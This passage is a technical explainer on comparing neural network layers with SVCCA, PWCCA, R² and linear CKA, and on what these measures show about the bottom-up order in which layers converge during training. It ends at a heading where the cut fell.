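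Raghu and colleagues found that 25 directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Accuracy rose steeply over the first few directions and then levelled off. They repeated the test on layers of 4,096 and 256 neurons. They also tried keeping individual neurons, chosen either at random or for having the largest activations, and needed far more neurons than directions to reach the same accuracy. They plot both baselines for the 4,096-neuron layer, but only random neurons for the 512-neuron layer and only the most active neurons for the 256-neuron layer. In a toy regression task, 30 directions of a 200-neuron layer were enough to produce an output that looked very similar to the original.

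This is good evidence that a few weighted sums of neurons can preserve most of a layer's contribution to accuracy in these networks. It is weaker evidence that the low-variance directions are noise, because the test ranked directions by how well they matched a second network rather than by variance, and both baselines used single neurons. A comparison with the top 25 principal components, or with 25 random mixtures of neurons, would have shown how much the choice of directions mattered beyond the use of mixtures.

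Raghu and colleagues used the same idea to compress networks. Let x be the output of a layer with n neurons and W the weights that the next layer applies to it. If P is a k × n matrix that projects x onto k chosen directions, the network can compute (WPᵀ)(Px) instead of Wx. On a CIFAR-10 network, they reduced five consecutive layers near the output to 0.35 of their original size with little effect on performance. They chose the directions in two ways, by comparing the layer with its counterpart in another network and by comparing it with the logits, the raw class scores at the network's output. Comparing with the logits gave better results, which makes sense because it selects directions for their relevance to the network's answer.

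They estimate that the method cuts a layer's parameters and computation to about k/n of the original. This estimate counts the smaller matrix WPᵀ but not P. If the network has to store P and multiply by it, the total for a next layer of m neurons is k/n + k/m of the original. Keeping 35% as many directions as neurons in a layer of 512 that feeds a layer of 256 would then require 0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05 times the original parameters and computation, so it would save nothing. The result is therefore better evidence of how many directions the network needs than of how much computation the method saves.

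Later work on language models is evidence against the premise that low-variance directions are noise. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) examined the final layer of GPT-2, where one or two directions carry most of the variance. Projecting the layer onto a 32-dimensional subspace chosen to retain 99% of the variance raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29.3 to 269. The model depended on hundreds of the low-variance directions that the projection discarded.

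*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compared the top 128 principal components in Mistral, a language model, with the 128 directions in which two of the model's layers correlated most. The sets overlapped by only 4%. Keeping the top principal components before running CCA could therefore remove most of the directions that CCA would have ranked highest.

A few enormous activations can also largely determine how many directions a variance threshold keeps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for 93.3% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, against about 4% in untrained copies. A 90% threshold would keep only that component, while a 99% threshold would keep at least nine, because each later component accounts for at most 0.74%. The number of directions SVCCA compares would thus depend heavily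 on the threshold, which nobody has derived from what the model does.

The SVCCA tutorial describes removing low-variance directions as a heuristic, based on the idea that they might not carry meaningful signal. It warns that this may fail for some networks, such as those with saturating activation functions, which flatten out for large inputs. No variance threshold works reliably either. Kornblith and colleagues tried several when matching layers across networks (a test described in a later section), and none revealed the networks' layer structure.

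### Two ways to lay out a convolutional layer

For each image, a convolutional layer produces c grids of numbers called channels, one per filter, each h positions high and w wide. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the channels for d images into the table that CCA needs.

When we compare the same layer in two networks, or at two moments in training, we can treat every position as an extra input, which gives a table with d·h·w rows and only c columns. This works because each row corresponds to the same image patch in both layers. Positions in layers at different depths have no natural correspondence, so we can instead treat every position in every channel as a separate neuron, which gives d rows and h·w·c columns.

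notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a copy of a later tutorial by the SVCCA authors, uses a layer with 64 channels of 16 × 16 positions and 1,000 images. With positions as inputs, the table has 256,000 rows and 64 columns. With positions as neurons, it would have 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns, and far more neurons than inputs is a situation in which CCA breaks down, as a later section explains.

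The choice of table also changes which matches CCA can find. If the table treats positions as inputs, CCA can mix channels but must use the same mixture at every position. It can combine the top left corner of one channel with the bottom right of another if positions are neurons instead, and matches of this kind are much easier to find and harder to interpret.

### The Fourier shortcut

Treating positions as neurons also takes a lot of computation. In the example, the covariance matrix of one layer would have 16,384² entries, or about 268 million. Raghu and colleagues found a way to break the matrix into small pieces with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

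The Fourier transform is the complex-number equivalent of an orthogonal map, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations, but it does change the structure of the covariance matrices. Suppose the data set contains every shifted copy of each image, with whatever leaves one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. Then the covariance between two positions in a channel depends only on the offset between them, because each image that produces a pair of activations in one place has a shifted copy that produces the same pair in any other. Matrices with this structure are called circulant, and the Fourier transform makes them diagonal.

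After the transform, a wave in one channel can correlate only with waves of the same frequency in other channels. CCA therefore splits into h·w separate problems, each with c neurons per layer. In the example, there are 256 blocks of 64 × 64 entries, about 1 million entries in total instead of 268 million. By the SVCCA paper's rough estimate, the amount of computation grows as the 2.5th power of a matrix's size, so the split reduces it by a factor of about 4,000.

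The result is exact if the data set contains all the shifted images and every layer up to the ones compared is a convolutional or pooling layer that wraps around at the edges. Real data sets do not contain every wrapped copy, and many networks pad the edges with zeros. Raghu and colleagues checked how much the missing copies matter by plotting the covariances within one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transformed matrix was approximately diagonal without any added shifts and exactly diagonal with all of them. The plots are encouraging, but they cover only one channel and do not measure the error in the final score.

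The shortcut made larger comparisons possible, and Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, used it to compare the layers of an ImageNet network with its outputs for individual classes. The later tutorial recommends simpler methods. For layers with grids of equal size, it treats positions as inputs and reports that dropping half of the rows saves time and barely changes the result. For grids of different sizes, it either averages each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel and image, or interpolates the smaller grid to match the larger one. Averaging discards all information about where in the image a filter responded, and interpolation relies on the two grids covering the image in the same way.

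## How PWCCA weights the correlations

SVCCA discards some directions and weights the rest equally. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the canonical correlations and takes a weighted average of them. Each correlation's weight depends on how much of one layer's activations its canonical variable accounts for. Morcos and colleagues got the idea from tracking individual correlations during training.

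### Directions that settle and directions that drift

Morcos et al. (2018) saved copies of a layer at many points in training and used CCA to compare each copy with the fully trained layer, both for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for recurrent language models. In every case, the network reached its final performance well before training ended, but many of the canonical correlations with the fully trained layer were still changing at that point. A plain average of the correlations would therefore suggest that the layer was far from finished, even though the network's performance had stopped improving.

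Morcos and colleagues then tested whether the directions that settle early stay settled. They ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through, and took the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest. They compared each group with the layer at other times in training. The 100 most correlated directions stayed stable, while the 100 least correlated quickly lost their correlation with the layer. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the network learns what it needs for the task by the middle of training, and that the unstable directions are probably noise.

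The selection explains part of this result, because directions chosen for agreeing between the early and halfway copies are likely to also agree with the copies in between. The second half of training is better evidence because it wasn't used to choose the directions.

The inference that drifting directions are noise is weaker. A network can rely on a direction that keeps changing and still have steady accuracy, provided the next layer's weights change with it. Removing the drifting directions and measuring accuracy would have tested this, but Morcos and colleagues don't report such a test. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, called the paper's claims well supported but noted that it didn't explore how a direction's stability, its importance and generalisation are related.

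### The weights

PWCCA's weights do not measure stability, which would require copies from several points in training. They rest on a further hypothesis, that canonical variables which account for more of a layer's output matter more to it. The method has four steps:

1. Run CCA on X and Y, and take the canonical variables h1, h2, ... of X.
2. Make them exactly orthonormal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, the step-by-step subtraction described earlier for the QR factorisation, because small numerical errors build up when a computer runs CCA.
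3. Give each canonical variable the weight αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where xⱼ is the j-th neuron vector of X and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product.
4. Compute PWCCA = (α1ρ1 + α2ρ2 + ...) / (α1 + α2 + ...).

The dot product ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ measures how much of the pattern hᵢ is in neuron j. The absolute value prevents dot products with opposite signs from cancelling out in the sum. Morcos and colleagues usually report the distance, 1 minus the score, so low values in their plots mean similar layers.

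In the running example, X has the neurons 10·e1 and e2, and its canonical variables are e1 (dog–cat) and e2 (day–night). Their weights are 10 and 1. With canonical correlations of 1 and 0.6, the score is

PWCCA = (10·1 + 1·0.6)/11 = 10.6/11 = 0.964

Mean CCA gives 0.8 for the same layers, and SVCCA gives 1 or 0.8 depending on the truncation rule. The day–night pattern accounts for 1% of the variance in X but gets 9% of the weight, because PWCCA adds up sizes rather than squared sizes.

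The weighting removes the sudden jumps that truncation can cause. Shrinking the dog–cat neuron by 1% in both layers lowered SVCCA from 1 to 0.8, but it lowers PWCCA only from 0.964 to 0.963. PWCCA also stays within 0.0005 of 1 with or without the disturbance to the shrunken neuron 0.01·e2, because that neuron has about a thousandth of the weight.

PWCCA also has no threshold to choose, which is why *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) used it. The paper found no consensus in the literature on which variant of CCA to prefer.

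Some recent papers define the weights differently. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define αᵢ as the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs, and say that this follows the reference code of Morcos and colleagues. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) use the same sum in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. The sum doesn't include the neurons' activations. Under the usual convention, every canonical variable has the same variance, so the sum mostly reflects how evenly a pattern is spread over the inputs. In the running example, the sum is 2 for both e1 and e2, so the weights are equal and the score is 0.8, the same as mean CCA. If the code behind these papers matches their formulas and uses that convention, their PWCCA scores are close to unweighted ones.

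### A test with artificial noise

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. In layer X, k neurons carried signal, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the other 200 − k carried weaker noise. Layer Y contained the same k signals after a random rotation, plus new noise. The value of k ranged from 20 to 199. A score that measured only the shared signal would be 1 for every k.

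As the share of signal fell, mean CCA increasingly underestimated what the layers had in common. PWCCA was "largely robust", and SVCCA came between the two.

A rough calculation from their recipe, taking the noise to be a tenth as large as the signal, explains the differences. With 100 signal neurons, 100 of the canonical correlations are 1 and the rest average about 0.19 by chance, so mean CCA is about 0.6. PWCCA gives each signal variable about ten times the weight of a noise variable, so it comes to about 0.93. With only 20 signal neurons, mean CCA drops to about 0.33, and PWCCA can't rise much above 0.5, because the 180 noise variables together outweigh the 20 signal variables. The signal then carries only about 92% of the variance, so SVCCA with a 99% threshold keeps most of the noise directions.

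Morcos and colleagues deliberately used weak noise in this test, on the grounds that networks can be compressed by pruning their small weights. But small weights and directions with small activations are different things, and the language-model results in the previous section are evidence that low-variance directions can matter. If the noise had been as strong as the signal, PWCCA would have given the directions roughly equal weights and lost its advantage. The test therefore supports PWCCA only where the unimportant directions are also weak.

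Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why the weighting was needed if SVD already removes the noise directions. The synthetic test partly answers this, since SVCCA did worse than PWCCA on it. The two remedies can also be used together. In at least one experiment on trained networks, Morcos and colleagues applied both the weights and a threshold to remove low-variance noise.

They considered one other way to deal with noise, a significance test that Bartlett published in 1941. It estimates how many of the canonical correlations are real, so that one can average only those. For each k, the hypothesis is that the first k correlations are real and the rest are due to chance. The test statistic is

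T_k = −(n − k − (p1 + p2 + 1)/2 + Σ_{i≤k} 1/ρᵢ²) · log Π_{i>k} (1 − ρᵢ²)

If the hypothesis is true, T_k follows a chi-squared distribution with (p1 − k)(p2 − k) degrees of freedom. Morcos and colleagues set the test aside because repeating it for successive values of k takes a lot of computation. The test also doesn't show whether a correlation is large enough to matter. With 10,000 inputs and one neuron in each layer, even a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the usual 5% level.

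### Which changes to a layer change the score

PWCCA takes its weights from only one layer, so PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) can differ. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues call their measure a pseudo-distance. In the running example, the two scores are equal because both layers have one strong neuron and one weak neuron. Multiplying the second neuron of X by 10 leaves the canonical correlations at 1 and 0.6 but changes the weights from X to 10 and 10, so the score falls to 0.8. The score with weights from Y stays at 0.964. Kornblith and colleagues add the scores from both directions before they compare layers, and Wu and colleagues average them.

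The same example shows that PWCCA is not invariant to invertible linear maps of X, the layer that supplies the weights. Such maps of the other layer leave PWCCA unchanged, because they change neither the canonical correlations nor the canonical variables of X.

PWCCA is not even invariant to rotations of X. Suppose X has the neurons 10·e1 + e2 and e2, which span the same plane as before. The weights are 10 for e1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for e2, and the score is 11.2/12 = 0.933. Rotating this layer by 45° can turn its neurons into (10·e1 + 2·e2)/√2 and 10·e1/√2. The weights are then 14.1 and 1.41, and the score is 0.964. The rotation preserves the distances between the photographs, but it changes the weights because the absolute values in the formula depend on how each pattern is divided among the neurons.

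Kornblith and colleagues accordingly list PWCCA as invariant only to rescaling a whole layer, not to linear or orthogonal maps. Klabunde and colleagues add that shifting the activations by a constant has no effect. They also list PWCCA as not invariant to permutations, which looks like a mistake because the weights are sums over all the neurons and do not depend on their order.

Ties between correlations also make the PWCCA score ambiguous. If two canonical correlations are equal, CCA doesn't determine their canonical variables uniquely, since any rotation of the pair works just as well. Take a layer of three uncorrelated neurons of length 1, with canonical correlations of 1, 1 and 0. If the first two canonical variables coincide with neurons, all the weights are 1 and the score is 0.67. If those two variables are instead equal mixtures of the two neurons, their weights rise to 1.41 each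 and the score is 0.74. Ties at exactly 1 are common when there are few inputs, and the signal correlations in the synthetic test were all tied at 1.

Other papers describe PWCCA as invariant to every invertible linear map. Armenta does so in the study of rescaled neurons from the previous section. The claim is true of the comparison there, which is between a layer and its own rescaled version. If Y = XA for some invertible A, every canonical correlation is 1, and

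PWCCA = (α1·1 + α2·1 + ...) / (α1 + α2 + ...) = 1

whatever the weights are. But invariance requires more than this. The score between X and any third layer must also stay the same when we replace X by XA, and for PWCCA it generally doesn't. The weights matter only when some correlations are below 1, which is the case in almost every comparison of separately trained networks.

### Squaring the weights gives linear regression

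Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA becomes the R² of linear regression, a much older measure, if we square both the correlations and the dot products in the weights. R² is the share of the total variance in X that we can explain by predicting each of its neurons from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y.

Assume that X has no more neurons than Y (p1 ≤ p2). The canonical variables of X then form an orthonormal basis for its subspace, so we can write each neuron as

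xⱼ = ⟨h1, xⱼ⟩h1 + ⟨h2, xⱼ⟩h2 + ...

Linear regression on Y projects each neuron onto the subspace of Y. The projection of hᵢ is ρᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is its partner among the canonical variables of Y, because hᵢ correlates with that partner and with no other canonical variable. The gᵢ are at right angles to one another, so the squared length of the part of neuron j that Y explains is

⟨h1, xⱼ⟩²ρ1² + ⟨h2, xⱼ⟩²ρ2² + ...

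Adding this up over all the neurons of X and dividing by their total squared length gives

R² = Σᵢ α′ᵢρᵢ² / Σᵢ α′ᵢ, with α′ᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩²

In the running example, the new weights are 100 and 1, so R² = (100 + 0.36)/101 = 0.994. Each weight is now proportional to the variance that the canonical variable explains in X. R² still depends on which layer we predict and still changes when we stretch that layer. But it is invariant to rotations, and ties no longer affect it, because rotating a vector doesn't change the sum of its squared entries.

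The condition p1 ≤ p2 is important because PWCCA divides only by the weights of the canonical variables that exist, so it ignores whatever a larger layer has outside them. Suppose X has the neurons 10·e1 and 10·e2, and Y has only 10·e1. There is one canonical correlation, equal to 1, so PWCCA is 1 even with the weights from X. Regression gives R² = 0.5, because Y contains nothing about the day–night half of X.

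### Linear CKA and canonical ridge

Regression weights the patterns in X by their variance but treats all directions in Y equally. Linear CKA weights both sides. To see this, write each layer in terms of its principal components. Let aᵢ be the pattern of the i-th component of X over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ its squared singular value. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

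mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² / p1

R² = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² / Σᵢ λᵢ

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

All three scores are weighted sums of the squared overlaps between every component of one layer and every component of the other, but they use different weights. PWCCA is similar, but it doesn't fit this form exactly because it uses absolute values.

The table gives the scores for the running example, before and after we multiply the second neuron of X by 10:

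| Score | Original X | Second neuron × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SVCCA, squared rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| PWCCA, weights from Y | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| R², predicting X from Y | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.71 |

SVCCA stays at 1 because it still drops the weak neuron from Y, leaving only the dog–cat direction to compare. Linear CKA falls even though the correlations don't change, because half of one layer's variance now comes from a pattern that accounts for 1% of the variance in the other.

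Canonical ridge, introduced earlier as ridge CCA, connects these scores. With a constant κ_X for layer X and κ_Y for layer Y, the sum of the squared overlaps becomes

Σᵢⱼ [λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ_X)] · [μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ_Y)] · ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩²

When both constants are zero, both fractions are 1 and every pair counts equally, as in mean squared CCA. When a constant is very large, its fraction is nearly proportional to the variance. If we divide by a suitable total in each case, making only κ_X large gives R², and making both constants large gives linear CKA. In the running example, setting both constants to 0, 1 and 10 gives scores of 0.68, 0.87 and 0.99, which approach the linear CKA score of almost 1.

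One could choose the constants by cross-validation, testing each candidate on inputs held out from the fit. Kornblith and colleagues object that this requires a lot of computation and that the result would depend on the number of inputs.

Williams and colleagues proposed a related measure that whitens each layer only partly, which Klabunde and colleagues call the partial whitening shape metric. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the original scale remains. At 0, the layers are fully whitened, and for two layers of equal size the measure is the angle whose cosine is mean CCA, about 37° in the running example. At 1, the layers are not whitened, and only rotations, shifts and overall rescaling leave the measure unchanged. Unlike PWCCA, the measure is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is a true distance. However, the user again has to decide how much the scale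 of each direction should count.

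## What the methods found about the order in which layers learn

Before the PWCCA paper compared layers with their finished versions, Raghu and colleagues saved copies of a network as it trained and used SVCCA to compare every layer of each copy with every layer of the finished network. Their convolutional network had 13 layers, counting pooling and batch normalisation, so each copy gives a 13 × 13 grid of scores. The diagonal compares each layer with its own final version. Plotting the diagonal over time gives one curve per layer, and every curve ends at 1 because the last copy is the finished network. By this measure, a layer converges early if its curve gets close to 1 early.

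### Bottom-up convergence in image classifiers

Raghu and colleagues tracked the convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. A residual network has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In both networks, layers near the input broadly reached their final representations before later layers did. This pattern is called bottom-up convergence.

The very top layers were an exception, probably because the top layer's outputs have to match the class labels. Once a network classifies most images correctly, those outputs can't change much more.

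Elsewhere in the grid, each batch normalisation layer is almost perfectly similar to the layer before it, for the reason given earlier. The residual network's grid also has stripes, because skip connections carry activations forward and keep later layers similar to earlier ones. Both patterns follow from the architecture, so they are a useful check on the method but not evidence about learning.

The bottom-up order is also partly a result of how learning is measured. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, so when a lower layer changes, the activations above it usually change too, even if the upper layers' weights stay fixed. A layer's curve therefore shows when that layer and all the layers below it have settled, which tends to be later for higher layers.

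### Freeze Training and its successors

If the lower layers finish learning first, updating them until the end of training wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another, from the bottom up. In a network with L layers, layer i stops after a fraction i/L of the training time. With ten layers, the first trains for 10% of the time and the fifth for half of it. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks in the same way.

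Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the activations, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Frozen layers still need the forward pass but not the backward one. If every layer needs the same amount of computation, and the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass (a common rule of thumb), Freeze Training would reduce a ten-layer network's backward computation by 45% and its total computation by about 30%.

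Freeze Training also appeared to improve both networks' accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs. Raghu and colleagues plot the gain but give no number for it in the text. They liken it to early stopping, a standard way to prevent overfitting, with a different stopping point for each layer. But the freezing schedule is evenly spaced rather than based on the SVCCA curves, and they report no test of freezing the layers in another order. The gain could come from training fewer weights for less time, regardless of which layers finish learning first.

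Later methods choose more carefully when to freeze layers. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes three of them: Egeria monitors each layer's training progress, SmartFRZ uses an attention mechanism to pick the layers, and SpFDE combines freezing with sparse training, which keeps many weights at zero. Storing the frozen layers' outputs could also avoid the forward pass through them, though the paper calls this a hypothetical solution.

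Some systems for training large language models still rely on the bottom-up order. *Balanced and Elastic End-to-end Training of Dynamic LLMs* (2025) assumes that earlier layers often converge faster, and addresses the uneven workload that freezing them can create. When different processors handle different layers, the processors with frozen layers have less work than the others.

Other systems freeze parameters without following a bottom-up order. *GradES* (2025) freezes each weight matrix once its gradient falls below a threshold. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it had frozen most matrices about 40% of the way through training. In a model with 0.6 billion, it froze none until step 1,600, by which point most matrices in the larger models were already frozen. *TimelyFreeze* (2026) sets a target share of parameters to freeze for each unit of work in a training pipeline and raises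 the share gradually, giving every parameter in a unit the same chance of being frozen. Freezing can evidently save computation without a strict order of layers, so its success is weak evidence that layers converge from the bottom up.

### Recurrent language models

Raghu and colleagues saw the same order in a stack of LSTM layers, a type of recurrent network, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Morcos and colleagues then applied PWCCA to LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger collection. In shallow networks, the lower layers clearly converged first on both datasets, and a deeper network showed a similar pattern on WikiText-2.

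Using the plain average of the correlations (mean CCA) noticeably changed the results for the deeper network. Suppose one layer has a strong direction that has settled and a weak one that is still drifting, with the same correlations and weights as the running example. Compared with its final version, this layer has a mean CCA of 0.80 and a PWCCA of 0.96. Another layer has two equally strong directions, each correlating at 0.9 with its final version, so both scores are 0.90. The first layer is therefore closer to its final state by PWCCA, but the second is closer by mean CCA.

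To support the weighted result, Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance. Both also showed bottom-up convergence, but with much more noise. These distances compare neurons one by one, which makes sense within a single training run, where each neuron keeps its position. Because they don't search for matching directions, the order is unlikely to be an artefact of CCA's search. But this control doesn't address the effect of lower layers on higher ones, since that affects all three measures.

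Saphra and Lopez (2018) found the opposite order in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*. They trained a two-layer LSTM for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on 227 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia. The first layer converged slightly after the second. They suggest that the amount of data explains the difference, because their model had already seen plenty of text in the early epochs.

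That explanation is plausible. The Penn Treebank training text has only about a million words, so one epoch on the Wikipedia text covers as many words as more than 200 passes through it. Saphra and Lopez took their measurements at the end of each epoch, so they would have missed any lead that the first layer had before the end of the first one. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its value whenever the loss on held-out text rose. Smaller updates slow down every layer, so part of the apparent convergence may come from these cuts.

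Saphra and Lopez also used SVCCA to study what a language model learned and when. They trained separate networks to predict the next word's part of speech, its semantic category or the Wikipedia article it came from, then compared these with the language model after each epoch. In the recurrent layers, similarity was highest with the part-of-speech network. Similarity with the source-article network was lowest and took longest to stabilise. Using the source article as a proxy for topic, they concluded that the model learns parts of speech before topics.

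They compared these scores with two baselines. Two language models trained from different random starts reached a similarity of only about 0.64, which served as a practical upper limit. For a lower limit, they trained the comparison networks on shuffled labels. The language model was consistently less similar to the real topic network than to the one trained on shuffled topics, so the topic score is poor evidence that the model represented topics.

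### How similar a layer is before training

A layer can also appear to converge early because its random starting state already resembles its final one. Suppose a lower layer starts at a similarity of 0.8 to its final state, and an upper layer starts at 0.4. When both have covered half of the remaining distance, their scores are 0.9 and 0.7. The lower layer looks further along, although both have progressed at the same rate. To correct for this, one could plot the share of the distance covered,

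progress(t) = (s(t) − s(0)) / (1 − s(0))

where s(t) is the layer's similarity to its final state at time t. Neither the SVCCA paper nor the PWCCA paper reports such a correction. Morcos and colleagues did measure untrained networks, but only when comparing networks of different widths.

CCA can give the first layer an especially high similarity to its trained version even before training begins. A first convolutional layer applies a linear map to small image patches before its nonlinearity. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues trained, the first layer has 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Sixty-four random filters will almost always capture all 27 dimensions of the patches, and 64 trained filters usually will too. If we treat each position as a separate input, the untrained and trained layers then span the same subspace, and every canonical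 correlation between them is 1 even if training has changed every weight. The nonlinearity and SVCCA's truncation can lower the score, but it may still start high.

Linear CKA does not have this problem, but a first layer can resemble its starting state under CKA too. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) used CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs, over training runs of up to 4,000 epochs. They mostly used a constant learning rate, which removes the effect of the schedule. In convolutional networks trained with the Adam optimizer, the first layer ended up more similar to a random, untrained layer than to itself at the epochs when the network generalised best.

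That first layer would therefore be more similar to its final state at the start of training than at the network's best epochs. Anyone who saw only the first part of the curve might conclude that the layer had barely needed to learn. The effect did not appear in vision Transformers or with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm, so it can't explain every bottom-up result.

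Untrained networks can score high in comparisons between models as well. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), pairs of untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A high score may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training, so studies of the order in which layers learn need an untrained baseline for each layer.

### Resetting layers to earlier weights

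A more direct way to test when a layer has learned enough is to reset its weights in the trained network to their values from earlier in training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this one layer at a time, without retraining, and measured the error. All the other layers keep their final weights, so the test separates a layer's own learning from changes in the layers below.

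In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its random starting weights ruined performance, but resetting the other layers did little or no harm. VGG networks, a family of deep convolutional networks, showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. This doesn't contradict the SVCCA curves, since an upper layer's activations can keep changing during training even when the changes to its own weights matter little.

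In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread throughout the network. In a 152-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, resetting a single block other than the first in its stage raised the error from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. But Zhang and colleagues found that resetting all the insensitive layers at once hurt performance, so the upper layers may be dispensable only one at a time.

Researchers also disagree about why shallow layers settle first. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima, where the loss changes less around the solution for shallow layers, so their gradients are more stable and they can train faster. It also finds that shallow layers tend to learn the smooth, low-frequency parts of the target function, and deep layers the high-frequency parts.

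Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, list two other explanations from the literature. Shallow layers may stay close to their starting weights, or their gradients may vanish as the loss falls. They point out that some of the explanations conflict, because a layer might stop changing when it has reached a good state or when the training signal no longer reaches it. A similarity curve looks the same in both cases. The size of the weight change doesn't settle the question either, since Zhang and colleagues found no obvious link between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much resetting them hurt performance.

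### Transformers and language-model checkpoints

Most current language models are Transformers. Each of their layers has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP part, which processes each word separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running total that passes through the network. Researchers can repeat the 2017 measurement on the Pythia models, a family of Transformers of different sizes, because they come with many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

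In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used linear CKA to compare checkpoints of five Pythia models with the final versions. They measured what each component adds to the residual stream rather than the stream itself, which also contains the outputs of all earlier layers. Earlier layers converged faster in every model, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the order extends beyond small image classifiers and does not depend on CCA. However, they report raw similarity without correcting for starting similarity, although their checkpoints include the untrained model needed to do so.

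Larger models also stabilized earlier. After 20% of training, the average CKA in the largest model was 0.8 for the MLP parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by then, but an average of 0.7 is somewhat low for that description.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used another measure on the three Pythia models from 70 to 410 million parameters. The measure represents each layer with a dictionary of stored activations and compares the dictionaries across checkpoints. The first two layers reached a similarity of about 1 to their final state in the last third of training. This agrees with the bottom-up order, but the layers converged much later than the CKA results for large models suggest at first glance.

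*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) analyzed weights instead of activations, which avoids the influence of lower layers on higher ones. It fitted a curve to the spectrum of each weight matrix in two small Transformers and tracked the curve's exponent during training. The exponent was more stable in the shallowest layer than in deeper ones. This supports the bottom-up order only weakly, since a matrix can change a lot while the shape of its spectrum stays the same.

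Some Transformers show no clear order. Sharon and Dar found that the layers of a vision Transformer changed in step with one another, unlike those of a residual network, and attributed this to the Transformer's skip connections. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) tracked SVCCA as a Transformer trained. The mean score fell sharply early on and then gradually stabilised, and every layer followed the same trend.

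*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a top-down pattern. It used RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a layer's activations effectively occupy, and found that the activations collapse into fewer dimensions before a model acquires a new ability. The collapse was deepest near the output in all 32 combinations of task and model size. At the low point in one of the smallest models, the first layer had 8.2 effective dimensions and the last had 1.7.

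This result does not refute bottom-up convergence, although the paper presents it as inconsistent with the idea that features build up from the bottom. The figures measure how far each layer collapses, not which layer collapses or reaches its final state first, so the last layer could collapse furthest and still be the last to settle.

### Comparing layers with class outputs

Raghu and colleagues also used CCA to find where in a network information about each class appears. They compared the layers of a residual network trained on ImageNet with the logits of five classes: firetruck, two breeds of terrier, husky and Eskimo dog. A single logit forms a matrix with one column, so CCA gives only one correlation per layer, between the logit and the best-matching weighted sum of the layer's neurons.

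The correlation for firetruck rose at shallower layers than the correlations for the dog breeds, and the two breeds in each pair had nearly identical curves. Raghu and colleagues concluded that firetrucks are easier for the network to learn and that CCA reflects the meaning of the classes. The first conclusion goes beyond the measurement, because the curves track depth in the network rather than time in training. A network may need few layers to recognise a class but still take many training steps to learn it.

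The second conclusion holds in only one direction. If two breeds look alike, their logits rise and fall on many of the same photographs, so any layer will predict both about equally well. But two unrelated classes can also have matching curves if they are equally hard to predict. Comparing the weighted sums themselves would show whether the network recognises two classes by the same features.

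## What the methods found about networks trained separately

Two networks trained from separate random initializations may have nothing in common except their outputs, unlike two copies from one training run. Researchers who compared separately trained networks reached opposite conclusions about how similar they are.

### Do two runs learn the same middle layers?

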